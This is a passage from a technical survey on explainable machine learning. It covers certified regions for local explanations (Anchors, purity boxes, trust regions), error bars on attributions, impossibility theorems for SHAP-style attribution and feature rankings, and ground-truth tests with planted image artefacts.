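No single explanation is accurate in every neighbourhood, but several methods compute the region where each of their explanations applies. A person with a new case can then check whether it falls inside that region before relying on the explanation. Other methods compute a margin of error for each number in an attribution.

### Anchors

Suppose a LIME explanation of the review "This movie is not bad" gives "not" a positive weight. The weight doesn't show which other reviews it holds for, and in "not good" the same word has a negative weight. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, replaced the weights with rules. For this review, the rule is that if a review contains both "not" and "bad", the model will almost certainly classify it as positive.

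Let $A$ be a rule that the input $x$ satisfies, and let $D$ be a distribution of altered copies of $x$. The rule's *precision* is the chance that a copy satisfying the rule gets the same prediction as $x$, and its *coverage* is the chance that a copy satisfies the rule at all:

$$\text{prec}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim D}\bigl[f(z) = f(x) \mid A(z)\bigr], \qquad \text{cov}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim D}\bigl[A(z)\bigr].$$

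An anchor is a rule whose precision reaches a chosen threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. Adding conditions can raise precision, but it lowers coverage. For the refused loan applicant with all four problems, with all sixteen combinations equally likely, the figures are:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 3/16 | 1 |
| Short history, high utilisation | 3/4 | 1/4 |
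| Short history, high utilisation, delinquency | 1 | 1/8 |
| All four problems | 1 | 1/16 |

The last two rules both pass, and the search selects the shorter one because it covers twice as many cases. The search starts from the empty rule, tries adding each possible condition, and samples altered copies until it identifies the most precise candidates. It keeps the best ten, extends those, and finally returns the passing rule with the highest coverage.

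Ribeiro and colleagues simulated users who applied one explanation to unseen cases from three datasets. Depending on the dataset and model, anchors gave the right prediction in 93% to 99.7% of the cases they covered, while LIME's formula, applied to every case, was right in 66% to 81%. But the average anchor covered only 1% to 29% of cases. A study with 26 students found a similar tradeoff between accuracy and coverage. On income data, students who had seen one anchor made predictions in only 43% of cases, but all of those predictions were correct. Students who had seen one LIME explanation made predictions in 89% of cases, and 68% of those were correct. After two explanations, a slightly higher share of predictions was correct with LIME than with anchors.

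An anchor can also be correct but nearly useless. The model gave one man a 57% chance of having an income above $50,000, close to the point where its prediction would flip. His anchor needed nine conditions, including his race, age band and blue-collar job, and showed little more than that the prediction was a close call.

### A box around the input

Anchors divide continuous features into bands, such as ages 29 to 37. In *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024) search for the region's limits directly. Given a model $f$, a surrogate $g$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$, they count an input $x$ as faithful when $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ differ by less than $\epsilon$.

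The region is a box, defined by a lower and an upper limit for each feature. Its *purity* is the share of its volume that consists of faithful inputs. The goal is to find the largest box by volume that contains the explained input and has a purity of at least $\rho$, say 99%.

With one feature, the box is an interval. The tangent to $x^3$ at 1 stays within 0.25 of the curve from about 0.70 to 1.28. The tangent method failed at this input when its explanation had to hold for 0.5 on each side, but the explanation does hold over this shorter range.

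With many features, the obvious approach is to sample points from the whole input space and draw the largest box that contains no unfaithful ones. Havasi and colleagues report that this almost always produces a box with a purity near zero, because the samples leave huge gaps. They build the box up instead:

1. Vary one feature at a time, holding the others at their values in the explained input, and find an interval for each.
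2. Randomly divide the features into halves, and those halves into smaller groups. Solve the small groups first, then merge them by adding one feature at a time. The limits already found keep each new search small.
3. At every step, sample points until 100 of them are faithful, and find a large box that contains no unfaithful ones.
4. Test that box on fresh random points. If any point fails, add it to the known failures and search again.

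The method assumes that limits found for a few features will still contain the best box once more features can vary. When this is false, the resulting box may be smaller than necessary, but the test in step 4 still protects its purity.

### How many points the test needs

Suppose a box has a purity below 99%. Then $M$ random points from it will all pass with a probability below $0.99^M$. To keep the risk of accepting such a box to 1%, we need $0.99^M \le 0.01$, or

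$$M \ge \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.99} \approx 458.2.$$

So 459 points without a failure are enough, however many features the model has. A purity of 99.9% at the same confidence would require 4,603 points. The accepted boxes tend to be much purer than the guarantee requires, because a single failure rejects a box. Even a box with a purity of 99.9% passes the 459-point test only 63% of the time. Havasi and colleagues measured purities of around 99.99%.

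The calculation covers a single test, but the search tests many boxes. If it tried 100 boxes that each fell just short of 99%, the chance that at least one would pass is about 63%. Havasi and colleagues therefore divide the total risk $\delta$ among the tests, giving the $i$-th test a share proportional to

$$\frac{1}{i\,\log^2(i+1)},$$

scaled so that all the shares add up to $\delta$. For a total risk of 1%, the first test then needs 507 points, the tenth 983 and the hundredth 1,343.

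The guarantee also applies to each explanation separately, so a lender that attached a box to every notice at 99% confidence could expect up to 1% of the boxes to fall short of the stated purity.

### The cost of finding the largest box

Checking a box is cheap, but finding the largest one may not be. Havasi and colleagues prove this by constructing a faithful region with many possible extensions, or pockets, one for each way of choosing half of the $D$ features. In any one problem, at most one pocket is faithful, and the largest box is bigger if it can extend into that pocket. A sampled point lies in at most one pocket, so it can rule out only one possibility. The number of pockets is

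$$\binom{D}{\lfloor D/2 \rfloor},$$

which is 252 for 10 features, 184,756 for 20 and about 155 million for 30. A search has to check half of them on average.

This rules out an algorithm that always finds the largest box, or comes within a fixed factor of its volume, using few evaluations of the model. An algorithm could still find a large box in an ordinary problem, or guarantee the purity of the box it finds. In the experiments, the search used about 245,000 evaluations on a cancer dataset with 30 features.

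### What the boxes revealed

Havasi and colleagues checked whether a box could expose a misleading explanation. They paired each surrogate, which gave no weight to an important feature, with two random forests, one that ignored the feature and one that used it. On all five datasets, the boxes were much narrower along that feature when the forest used it. One box was also narrow for a forest that ignored the feature, because the search can miss the largest box. A wide box, which has passed the test, is therefore stronger evidence than a narrow one, which is a reason to investigate.

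They also compared their search with two simpler ones, which grew either a ball around the input or a box greedily, one side at a time. On the cancer data, with linear surrogates, the geometric mean volume of their boxes was $10^{14.7}$ times that of the greedy ones. In 30 dimensions, a ratio that large requires sides only about three times as long. A more informative comparison used artificial data with 10 features, where each input belonged to a known cluster. The new boxes contained 53% of the input's cluster, the greedy boxes 14% and the balls 0.5%. When a neural network replaced the random forest, the figure for the new boxes fell to 32%.

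### Inputs that never occur

Purity is a share of volume, so it counts every point in the box equally, whether or not such a case could exist. In a box that covers ages from 20 to 60 and credit histories from 0 to 40 years, nearly half the volume describes people whose credit history began before they turned 18. A surrogate could pass the test with 99% purity and still be wrong about most real applicants, if those applicants fell in the remaining 1%.

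However, uniform sampling is better suited to testing which features a model uses than to testing how it treats real applicants. On real records, a surrogate can match a model while using a feature the model ignores, as in Rudin's example of race and reoffending. Inside a box, every feature varies independently, so such a surrogate soon stops matching the model. This is also why uniform sampling could detect surrogates that left out an important feature.

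Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, prefer real inputs. They argue that models can behave erratically away from the data, and that a surrogate fitted there may capture noise at the expense of cases that matter. Their measure of error draws a real input $x$ and uses the explanation $g_{x'}$ of a nearby input $x'$ to predict the model's output at $x$:

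$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\bigl[(f(x) - g_{x'}(x))^2\bigr].$$

Real data is limited, though. LIME can generate as many altered copies as it needs, whereas methods such as MAPLE fit all their explanations to the same dataset, giving more weight to nearby points. Those explanations may fit the dataset well and fail on new inputs. Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

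$$\text{error on new data} \le \text{error on the sample} + O(\rho_S\,\mathcal{R}_S \ln m),$$

where $m$ is the number of data points. The term $\mathcal{R}_S$ measures how flexible the surrogates are and typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt{m}$. The term $\rho_S$ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap, from 1 when they all coincide to $\sqrt{m}$ when they are all separate. With 10,000 points, $\mathcal{R}_S$ is around 0.01, ignoring constants. In a simple setting where each neighbourhood takes in 1% of the data, $\rho_S$ is 10 and the product is 0.1. If each takes in a single point, $\rho_S$ is 100 and the product is 1, so collecting more data no longer helps.

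Narrowing the range could only improve the fit for the tangent method, but when explanations come from limited data, a range can be too narrow. In experiments on several regression datasets, Li and colleagues found that widening the neighbourhoods steadily increased the error on the sample but, over some widths, reduced the error on new data. The bound applies to the average over inputs, so it doesn't guarantee anything about one applicant's explanation. For images, neighbourhoods of practical size barely overlap, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

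### Certifying every point

A box with 99% purity can still contain failures. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that looks for a region with none. The region is a cube centred on the input, and the surrogate's *fidelity*, one minus its absolute error, must stay above a threshold everywhere inside. The algorithm samples points from a cube and doubles the width if all of them pass. If any point fails, it tries a width halfway back to the last cube that passed. The simplest version samples uniformly, while the most elaborate samples more heavily where fidelity has been low.

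The guarantee depends on how rare the bad points are. If a share $p$ of the region has a fidelity close to the minimum, then $Q$ uniform samples miss all of it with a probability of at most $e^{-Qp}$. For $p = 0.1\%$, that limit is 37% with 1,000 samples and 0.005% with 10,000. Users don't know $p$, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the sampled fidelities. If every sample missed a small area of bad points, the estimate would miss it too. The 459-point test avoids this problem because it guarantees only that failures are rare.

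On an artificial model with a known correct answer, the algorithm came close to the true half-width of the cube, one divided by the number of features. With 100 features, the half-width is 0.01, while the middle section of the model ran from −2 to 2. The cube was correct, but few other cases would fall inside it.

On real data, LIME's regions were typically much wider than SHAP's. SHAP usually matched the model exactly at the explained input but became inaccurate sooner away from it, while LIME had some error at the input but remained fairly accurate further away. A wider region therefore does not mean a better explanation of the input itself. For one case in a FICO credit dataset, LIME's fidelity was below the threshold of 0.75 even at the input, so it had no region at all, while SHAP had one.

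Dhurandhar and colleagues also reused LIME explanations for other cases in the credit data, which saved 80% of the queries to the model. They counted a case as covered if the 60% of features that LIME ranked highest fell within the region's limits. This condition is looser than the certificate requires, but fidelity usually stayed above the threshold. New explanations computed inside a region shared 85% of their top five features with the certified one, compared with 77% outside, so explanations didn't change sharply at the region's edge.

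### Error bars on attributions

LIME and the sampling version of SHAP estimate attributions from randomly altered copies of the input, so two runs on the same input can give different attributions. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) computes a *credible interval* for each attribution, a range that should contain its value with a stated probability. For one defendant in a dataset on reoffending, the intervals from 100 copies overlapped so much that no feature was clearly the most important, but with 2,000 copies one feature clearly was.

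The method also estimates how many more copies it needs. After $S$ copies, reaching an interval of width $W$ takes about

$$G = \frac{4 s^2 z^2}{\bar{\pi}\,W^2} - S$$

more, where $s^2$ is the squared error of the linear fit, $\bar{\pi}$ is the average weight of a copy, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% intervals. Halving the width takes four times as many copies in total. For images of the digit 4, the requirement ranged from 200 to 20,000 copies, depending on the image and the precision wanted, so a fixed default will be wasteful for some inputs and too small for others.

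Across the datasets, the 95% intervals contained the "true" values 91% to 97% of the time for LIME and 88% to 98% for SHAP. But Slack and colleagues obtained those values by running the same method with 10,000 copies. The intervals therefore measure how close a short run comes to a long one, which can itself be wrong about the model. On the loan model, if LIME weights all sixteen combinations equally, the interval for short history shrinks towards 2, although correcting the history alone would lower the refused applicant's score by 4.

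Slack and colleagues report a second useful quantity, the uncertainty in the error of the linear fit, which doesn't vanish with more sampling. In the loan example, the best formula is off by exactly 1 point on every application. This spread would remain however narrow the intervals became, so a user couldn't detect it from the intervals alone.

### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

Later work extends guarantees to other kinds of explanation. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, certify rationales. In one photograph, the patches that LIME selected were enough for a network to recognise a loggerhead turtle, but revealing three more patches changed its answer to "coral reef". They define the *stability rate* as the share of ways to reveal up to $r$ more features that leave the prediction unchanged. Estimating it to within $\varepsilon$,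 with a risk of error of $\delta$, takes

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, or 26,492 for an error of 0.01 at 99% confidence. If no sample changes the prediction, the 459-sample calculation applies again and shows that at most 1% of the additions would. Jin and colleagues call this certifying *hard stability*, which strictly means that no addition changes the prediction. In their image experiments, a rationale contained 49 of 196 patches. There are about 530,000 ways to reveal up to three of the others, so more than 5,000 could still change the answer.

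*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* bounds the *relevance error* of a linear explanation with few features. For a yes-or-no decision, this is the chance that the model decides differently on a case to which the explanation gives the same total as the input. Computing the best achievable relevance error for a neural network is intractable, but sampling can estimate the average squared gap between the explanation and the model. With $k$ features in the explanation, the relevance error is at most $(1 + e^{-\sigma})^k$ times that gap, where a larger $\sigma$ keeps the sampled cases closer to the input. For five features and an average squared gap of 0.02, the limit is 0.64 when $\sigma = 0$, which samples all cases equally, and just over 0.025 when $\sigma = 3$. At $\sigma = 3$, each feature has about a 5% chance of differing from the input, so the lower limit applies to cases very similar to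 the input.

For models simple enough to analyse, a proof can rule out rare exceptions that sampling might miss. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) computes sufficient reasons for neural additive models, which add up separate contributions from features or groups of features. On heart disease data, its method found a proven explanation for all 61 cases when the features outside the explanation could vary by 0.1. When those features could vary across their full range in the training data, it found one for 60 cases, and the explanations were longer.

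Guarantees can also fail when a method searches for its own test cases. *CONFEX* (2025) applies conformal prediction to counterfactual explanations. Conformal prediction uses held-out data to produce sets of labels that contain the right one at a chosen rate, assuming that new cases resemble the held-out ones. But a counterfactual is found by searching, and the simplest version of the method returned a point far from any data, where the guarantee didn't apply. The remedy is to require the guarantee to hold at each possible input instead of on average.

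### Right predictions, wrong reasons

In most of these regions, an explanation is certified to match the model's outputs, but its stated reason can still be false. The lender refuses every applicant who has a short history, high utilisation and a delinquency. A surrogate that refused all of them because of the colour of their cars would match every decision in that group. Comparing scores instead of decisions would expose this surrogate, but even identical scores can't show how a network computed them.

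A region based on observed data also can't reveal how a model uses a feature that never varies in that data. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, construct two models that differ only in the weight they give to a feature that is always zero in the test data. Suppose a lender's application form has a field for a mobile app that hasn't launched yet. One model ignores the field and the other adds 5 points to the score of anyone who applies through the app. Accuracy, calibration and every other statistic computed from the models' predictions on the test data will be identical. The explanation "the app makes no difference" is false for the second model, but the error will appear only after the launch.

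Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that detecting such a difference requires access to the model's structure, such as its weights or gradients. But their theorem covers only checks on outputs for the test data. An auditor who can submit made-up applications could fill in the app field and watch the score change. Havasi and colleagues limited each feature in their boxes to its range in the data, which here is a single value, so their boxes wouldn't reveal the problem. The auditor would have to set the range from what the application form allows.

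## What no attribution method can guarantee

Most of the guarantees in the previous section came from running the model on fresh inputs. Someone who has only a list of attributions must infer the model's behaviour from it, and two impossibility theorems limit those inferences. One concerns how the output responds to a small change in a feature, and the other concerns feature rankings that are supposed to stay the same after retraining.

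### Equal attributions, opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its attributions always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline distribution $\mu$:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)].$$

An attribution method is *linear* if, for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions, it gives each feature the attribution that feature would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

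For a model that is such a sum, the two properties settle every attribution. Feature $j$ receives its function's value at the input minus that function's average over the baseline, and the shape of the function near the input makes no difference. Suppose one term in a lender's risk score depends only on card utilisation, the applicant is at 60%, and the baseline is 0%. Here are three possible versions of that term, with straight lines between the listed values:

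| Version | At 0% | At 50% | At 60% | At 70% | Attribution | Effect of paying down to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | +2 | Score falls by 1 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | +2 | Score rises by 1 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −2 | Score falls by 1 |

A and B have the same attribution, but paying down the card helps the applicant under A and hurts them under B. A and C are identical between 50% and 70%, yet their attributions have opposite signs.

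The construction works for any baseline with some weight outside the range of interest. We keep the function unchanged inside the range and tilt it outside until the baseline average gives any attribution we choose. Bilodeau and colleagues use this construction to prove that every attribution value is compatible with every local behaviour. They assume continuous features and a class of possible models that includes functions made of a few straight pieces, which neural networks of moderate size can reproduce. The failure occurs in the neighbourhood of the explained input itself, whereas the no-free-lunch theorem showed only that an explanation can fail in some neighbourhood.

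### Why the attribution cannot beat a guess

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone running a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the score rises with utilisation near the applicant's value, and the alternative that it falls. After seeing the attribution $\phi$, the user rejects the null hypothesis with probability $h(\phi)$. *Specificity* is the lowest probability of keeping the null hypothesis among all models for which it is true. *Sensitivity* is the lowest probability of rejecting it among all models for which the alternative is true. For any complete and linear method, and any rule $h$,

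$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

The proof uses only versions A and B. Both have an attribution of 2, so the user rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability, $h(2)$, for each. Specificity is at most $1 - h(2)$ because of A, and sensitivity is at most $h(2)$ because of B, so their sum is at most 1. A user who ignored the model and tossed a coin would reach that limit, scoring 0.5 on each.

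Because those definitions take the lowest value across models, a rule that gave the right answer for every model except A and B would still fail. The theorem therefore doesn't show that SHAP is 50% reliable, since training might rarely produce a model like B.

Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this with an average-case result. In one example, the model is $f(x) = ax^2 - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the input is 1. The baseline has mean 0 and a mean square between 1/2 and 1. The slope at the input is $2a - 1$, which is positive when $a$ is above 1/2. The attribution is $a(1 - \mathbb{E}[X^2]) - 1$, which is positive only when $a$ exceeds a threshold above 2. The signs disagree when $a$ is between 1/2 and that threshold, which happens 29% to 31% of the time. The attribution is therefore little better than always answering "the output falls" without looking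 at the model, which would be wrong 31% of the time.

### What happened with trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether ordinary training avoids the problem by training ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. At 20 test inputs, they asked whether raising a feature increased the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They found the true answers by running the network on 20 copies of the input, with the feature moved by up to 10% of its range.

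SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images, where each pixel counted as a feature. Integrated Gradients also did better with one baseline than with another, and a user could not have known in advance which to choose.

These networks learned from real data in the usual way, so the failure isn't limited to functions designed to cause it. But the networks were small, and both questions were about small changes. The experiments didn't test whether SHAP correctly described the comparison with the baseline.

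### A weaker claim, a narrower domain or a direct query

The attribution of +2 is true of both A and B if it means that this term is 2 points higher than at the baseline. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* distinguishes faithful explanations from informative ones, which must also contain something that the prediction doesn't. In that sense, the +2 is informative about the score at 0% utilisation but not about the score at 50%. The first theorem therefore mainly limits what SHAP and Integrated Gradients can show. Their values can still be exactly right for every model if they are read as shares of a difference from a baseline.

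A user who wants to keep the stronger claim about the effect of a small change has to apply it to a narrower set of cases. All the usual methods recover the behaviour of a linear model, but Bilodeau and colleagues point out that just limiting how steep the model can be isn't enough. The theorem also doesn't cover yes-or-no features. In the loan model, the delinquency's attribution of 3, measured from a problem-free applicant, is exactly the effect of correcting it, because the feature has no values between 0 and 1.

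Even so, attributions of yes-or-no features can mislead when features interact. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that treated eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero as having no effect on survival. This reading is unreliable because opposite effects can cancel, as Létoffé and colleagues described. The theorem isn't the reason, since each criterion is either applied or dropped.

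Another option is to switch to the plain gradient, which is positive for A and negative for B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always detects whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided the gradient exists and the change is small enough. How small the change must be depends on the model, and the gradient can fail over a moderate range.

The most dependable alternative is to run the model again. One query at 50% utilisation distinguishes A from B. A broader question takes more queries. Suppose we want to know whether the output rises by at least $\varepsilon$ anywhere in a range of width $\delta$, and the slope never exceeds $L$. Any such rise must extend a distance of $\varepsilon/L$ on either side of its peak, so a random query lands on it with a probability of $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$. If $n$ queries raise no false alarms, then

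$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \Bigl(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, a range of 0.05 and a rise of 0.01, each query has a 40% chance of success, so five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. If ten features can change at once, the chance per query falls to $0.4^{10}$. Bilodeau and colleagues say that roughly 20,000 queries then give a sensitivity of over 90%, but by the formula it takes about 22,000.

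Even that figure is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the whole affected region lies inside the range. If the peak is at the edge, the range cuts off half the region along each feature. One feature then needs 11 queries, and ten features need about 22 million. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no querying strategy can avoid this kind of exponential growth in the worst case. Repeated queries are therefore practical for a question about one or two features but can't replace a general explanation. For example, a lender who knows in advance that applicants will ask about paying down a card can answer that question exactly.

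### Near-equal models that rank features oppositely

People also use attributions to rank features across a whole dataset. A feature's *aggregate SHAP value* is the average of its absolute SHAP values over the data. Practitioners commonly discard the features with the lowest aggregate values, according to *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025). Retraining the model can change the ranking.

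Suppose a lender records each applicant's utilisation twice, as readings $a$ and $b$ from two credit bureaus, and the best possible prediction is $2a + 2b$. One training run might produce $3a + b$ and another $a + 3b$. Each differs from the best prediction by the difference between the readings, so if both readings have a variance of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$, each model's mean squared error is $2(1-\rho)$. That is 2 for uncorrelated readings but 0.04 at a correlation of 0.98. At that correlation, both models would predict almost as well as possible but rank the bureaus in opposite orders.

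Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking can cope with such a pair of models and have all three of these properties:

- *Faithful*: if one feature has a larger attribution than another in a model, it ranks higher.
- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for every model.
- *Complete*: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

A complete ranking must put one bureau first, say $a$. If the ranking is stable, $a$ also comes first for the model $a + 3b$. But a ranking faithful to that model puts $b$ first, which is a contradiction.

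"Complete" means something different here than in the first theorem, where it meant that attributions add up to the right total. For an applicant with both readings at 1 and a baseline of 0, the two models have attributions of (3, 1) and (1, 3). Their average, (2, 2), is complete in the first sense because it still adds up to 4, but incomplete in the second because it leaves the two bureaus tied. Caraker and colleagues misread the earlier theorem as proving that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but SHAP has both.

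The proof doesn't depend on how the attributions are calculated, so switching methods doesn't avoid the problem. Using SHAP on breast cancer data, Caraker and colleagues found that 41% of feature pairs changed order in more than 10% of retrained models. The figure was 91% for permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy drops when a feature's values are shuffled.

### What the computer-checked proof covers

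Caraker and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a programming language for verifying proofs. The formal version contains 305 theorems and lemmas, and the check exposed two contradictions in their original assumptions. The central theorem assumes only that two models with opposite rankings exist. As they concede in an appendix, it is then little more than the observation that one ranking can't agree with two that conflict. The important question is how often such models arise.

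The paper's main argument relies on symmetry. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in any trained model produces an equally accurate model with the attributions reversed. Interchangeable features must be about equally useful as well as correlated. In data from the lender Lending Club, the most strongly correlated pair had a correlation of 0.86, but their ranking stayed stable because one feature mattered much more than the other. The paper's subtitle, which refers only to collinearity, is therefore too broad.

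Lean also can't check whether an assumption fits real software. For boosted trees, Caraker and colleagues assume a simple pattern in how often the trees use each feature, and correctly derive from it that one of two correlated features will receive $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the attribution of the other, or 5.26 times at a correlation of 0.9. But when they counted how often trained models used each feature, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth, so the assumption describes these models poorly.

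### How often rankings flip

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, varying the random seed. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a *flip rate* above 10%, meaning that more than two of the 20 models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

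The survey reports 68% as a conservative lower bound because 20 models will often miss a pair whose true flip rate is just 10%. But the survey can also overcount. A pair with a true flip rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold by luck, and one such pair is enough for a dataset to count as unstable. With ten independent pairs like that, the chance that at least one crosses is 54%. The survey is good evidence that unstable pairs are common in large tables, but it doesn't show that 68% of rankings are wrong or that the unstable pairs are usually near the top.

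In a simulation of lending, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models on 10,000 loan applications that included five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. For 43% of the 6,602 applicants who were denied, the main reason for denial depended on which model the lender consulted. The problem also occurs outside boosted trees. *Signal or noise?* compared neural networks that classified electrocardiograms accurately and differed only in their random seeds, and found an average correlation of just 0.52 between their attribution maps.

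### Averaging over retrained models

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose DASH, a method that trains many models and averages their attributions. DASH reports a tie when the average difference between two features is not statistically significant, giving up completeness in exchange for stability.

The number of models needed depends on the *gap* $\Delta$, the average difference between the two attributions, and the *noise* $\sigma$, the standard deviation of that difference from one model to the next. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, keeping the chance that the average reverses the true order below 5% takes

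$$M \ge 1.645^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. When the noise is three times the gap, this gives 2.71 × 9 ≈ 24.4, or 25 models.

The summary of the paper promises something stronger, that 25 models bring the flip rate below 1%. At this level of noise that would take 49. "Flip rate" also has a second meaning in the paper, the chance that two independent results disagree with each other, which is nearly twice as high:

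| Models averaged | Chance of reversing the true order | Chance that two separate averages disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 47% |
| 25 | 4.8% | 9% |
| 49 | 1.0% | 1.9% |

With 25 models, the significance test would give a tie about 60% of the time, even though one feature matters more on average. In one of the paper's comparisons on artificial data, the flip rate with 25 models was still 3% to 4%.

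Some pairs of features need far more models. For two size measurements in the breast cancer data, the noise was almost seven times the gap, so the formula requires about 120 models. The measured flip rate was still 30% with 25 models. It fell to zero with 50, but Caraker and colleagues had trained only 50 models, so any two averages of 50 different models would be identical. If two features matter exactly equally, there is no order for any number of models to reveal.

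### Does explaining one fixed model escape?

A lender that uses the model $3a + b$ can rank bureau $a$ first, and that ranking is faithful and complete. The second theorem applies only if the lender also wants the ranking to hold for models it might have trained instead. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that their result is about the set of near-equal models, and that a fixed pipeline with a fixed seed gives a reproducible ranking.

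The second theorem limits rankings that are meant to hold for all retrained models. If two features are interchangeable, any fixed order is wrong for half of those models, so the ranking's reliability on that pair can't exceed 50%. Reporting a tie avoids the error but is a weaker claim. A user who needs a definite order would have to restrict the domain to pairs with a clear gap. For a single deployed model, the theorem neither lowers the reliability a method can reach nor narrows its domain.

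This affects what a lender should tell refused applicants. Caraker and colleagues argue that a notice based on one model is a coin flip, and that the lender should report the averaged ranking, with correlated features tied. But the lender used one particular model to refuse the applicant. If that model is $3a + b$, a notice that gives the two bureaus equal weight is false, however stable it is. The notice has to describe the factors the lender scored, and the lender never used the other 24 models to score anyone. The instability in the simulation is a reason to question whether the decision process treats applicants consistently, since near-equal models may also lead to different applicants being refused, but it isn't evidence that the notices misdescribed the models behind them.

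Averaging is the better choice when a claim isn't about one specific model. A medical researcher who wants to know which measurements help to predict cancer has no special interest in the model produced by one particular random seed. Fixing the seed wouldn't help this researcher. When Caraker and colleagues held the seed constant and trained on different samples of the breast cancer data, 45 pairs of features were still unstable.

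## Measuring faithfulness on models whose reasoning is known

The two impossibility theorems show that some explanations must fail, but not how often they fail on the models people train. Measuring that requires correct answers to compare the explanations with. A lender can check its predictions against repayment records, but explanations of neural networks generally have no correct answers to check against, as Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*.

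The most direct way to measure an explanation method's faithfulness is to apply it to models whose reasons the tester already knows and count how often it finds those reasons. Researchers call this independent knowledge of a model's reasons *ground truth*.

### Building in the answer

One option is to write the model by hand, as with the loan formula, and check each explanation against it. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides such tests, pairing datasets with models whose correct attributions follow from their formulas. The tester still has to choose a convention for what counts as correct. *XAI-Units* defines the correct attribution relative to a baseline input, usually zero. On the loan model, the Shapley rule with a zero baseline gives history and utilisation 2 points each, but a tester interested in the effect of correcting one of them alone would count 4 points each as correct.

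Hand-written models may have little in common with trained ones, so other researchers generate data from a known function and train a model on it. The model may, however, learn a different rule that fits the data equally well. If a lender's data came from a formula that used only bureau $a$'s reading of utilisation, a network might still learn to use bureau $b$'s. *ShapBPT* (2026) addresses a similar problem with photographs, where a network may recognise an object from only one part of it, in which case the object's full outline is the wrong standard for judging an explanation. The paper repeats its experiment with an artificial model whose output is the share of the object's pixels that are visible. The correct explanation is then known, but the model is no longer a neural network.

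A tester can also plant a feature and arrange the training data so that no model can do well without it. A lender could take old applications, replace each repayment outcome with a coin toss, and add a made-up field that contains A for "repaid" and B for "defaulted". Any model that predicts these outcomes accurately must be using the field, and an explanation that leaves it out is wrong.

Assigning labels by coin toss is essential because otherwise the original contents of a picture may also predict its label. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) re-examined an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which the background perfectly predicted the animal. The dataset's creators had assumed that the background was the only correct explanation. But a network trained on those pictures was also accurate when shown only the animal, so an explanation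 that highlighted the animal might have been right.

### Planted artefacts in bird photographs

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, each to distinguish two similar species of bird. They assigned the labels at random and then altered every photograph in one of the two new classes, for example by adding a watermark or by blurring or brightening part of the image. On a test set of 200 photographs, a network that ignored the alteration would have about a 0.3% chance of getting at least 60% right. Seventy of the networks got more than 95% right.

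For those networks, Zhou and colleagues measured how much of each heatmap's total weight fell inside the region that the alteration could affect. They expected nearly all of the weight to fall there. SHAP, the best of the five methods, put an average of 69% there. The regions covered an average of 40% of the image, so a random heatmap would have averaged 40%, and SHAP got about halfway from random to perfect. Its success also depended heavily on the type of alteration.

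The heatmaps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. A network might choose one class when it detects the watermark and the other by default, so the reason for the default choice is an empty patch of the photograph. To avoid penalizing methods for highlighting that patch, Zhou and colleagues counted highlighting as correct anywhere a watermark could have appeared.

The target of nearly 100% may be too strict for some alterations. A network could detect a brightened patch by comparing it with its surroundings, and then pixels outside the patch would be part of the real reason for its prediction. This matters less for watermarks, which a network can recognise without using the surrounding pixels.

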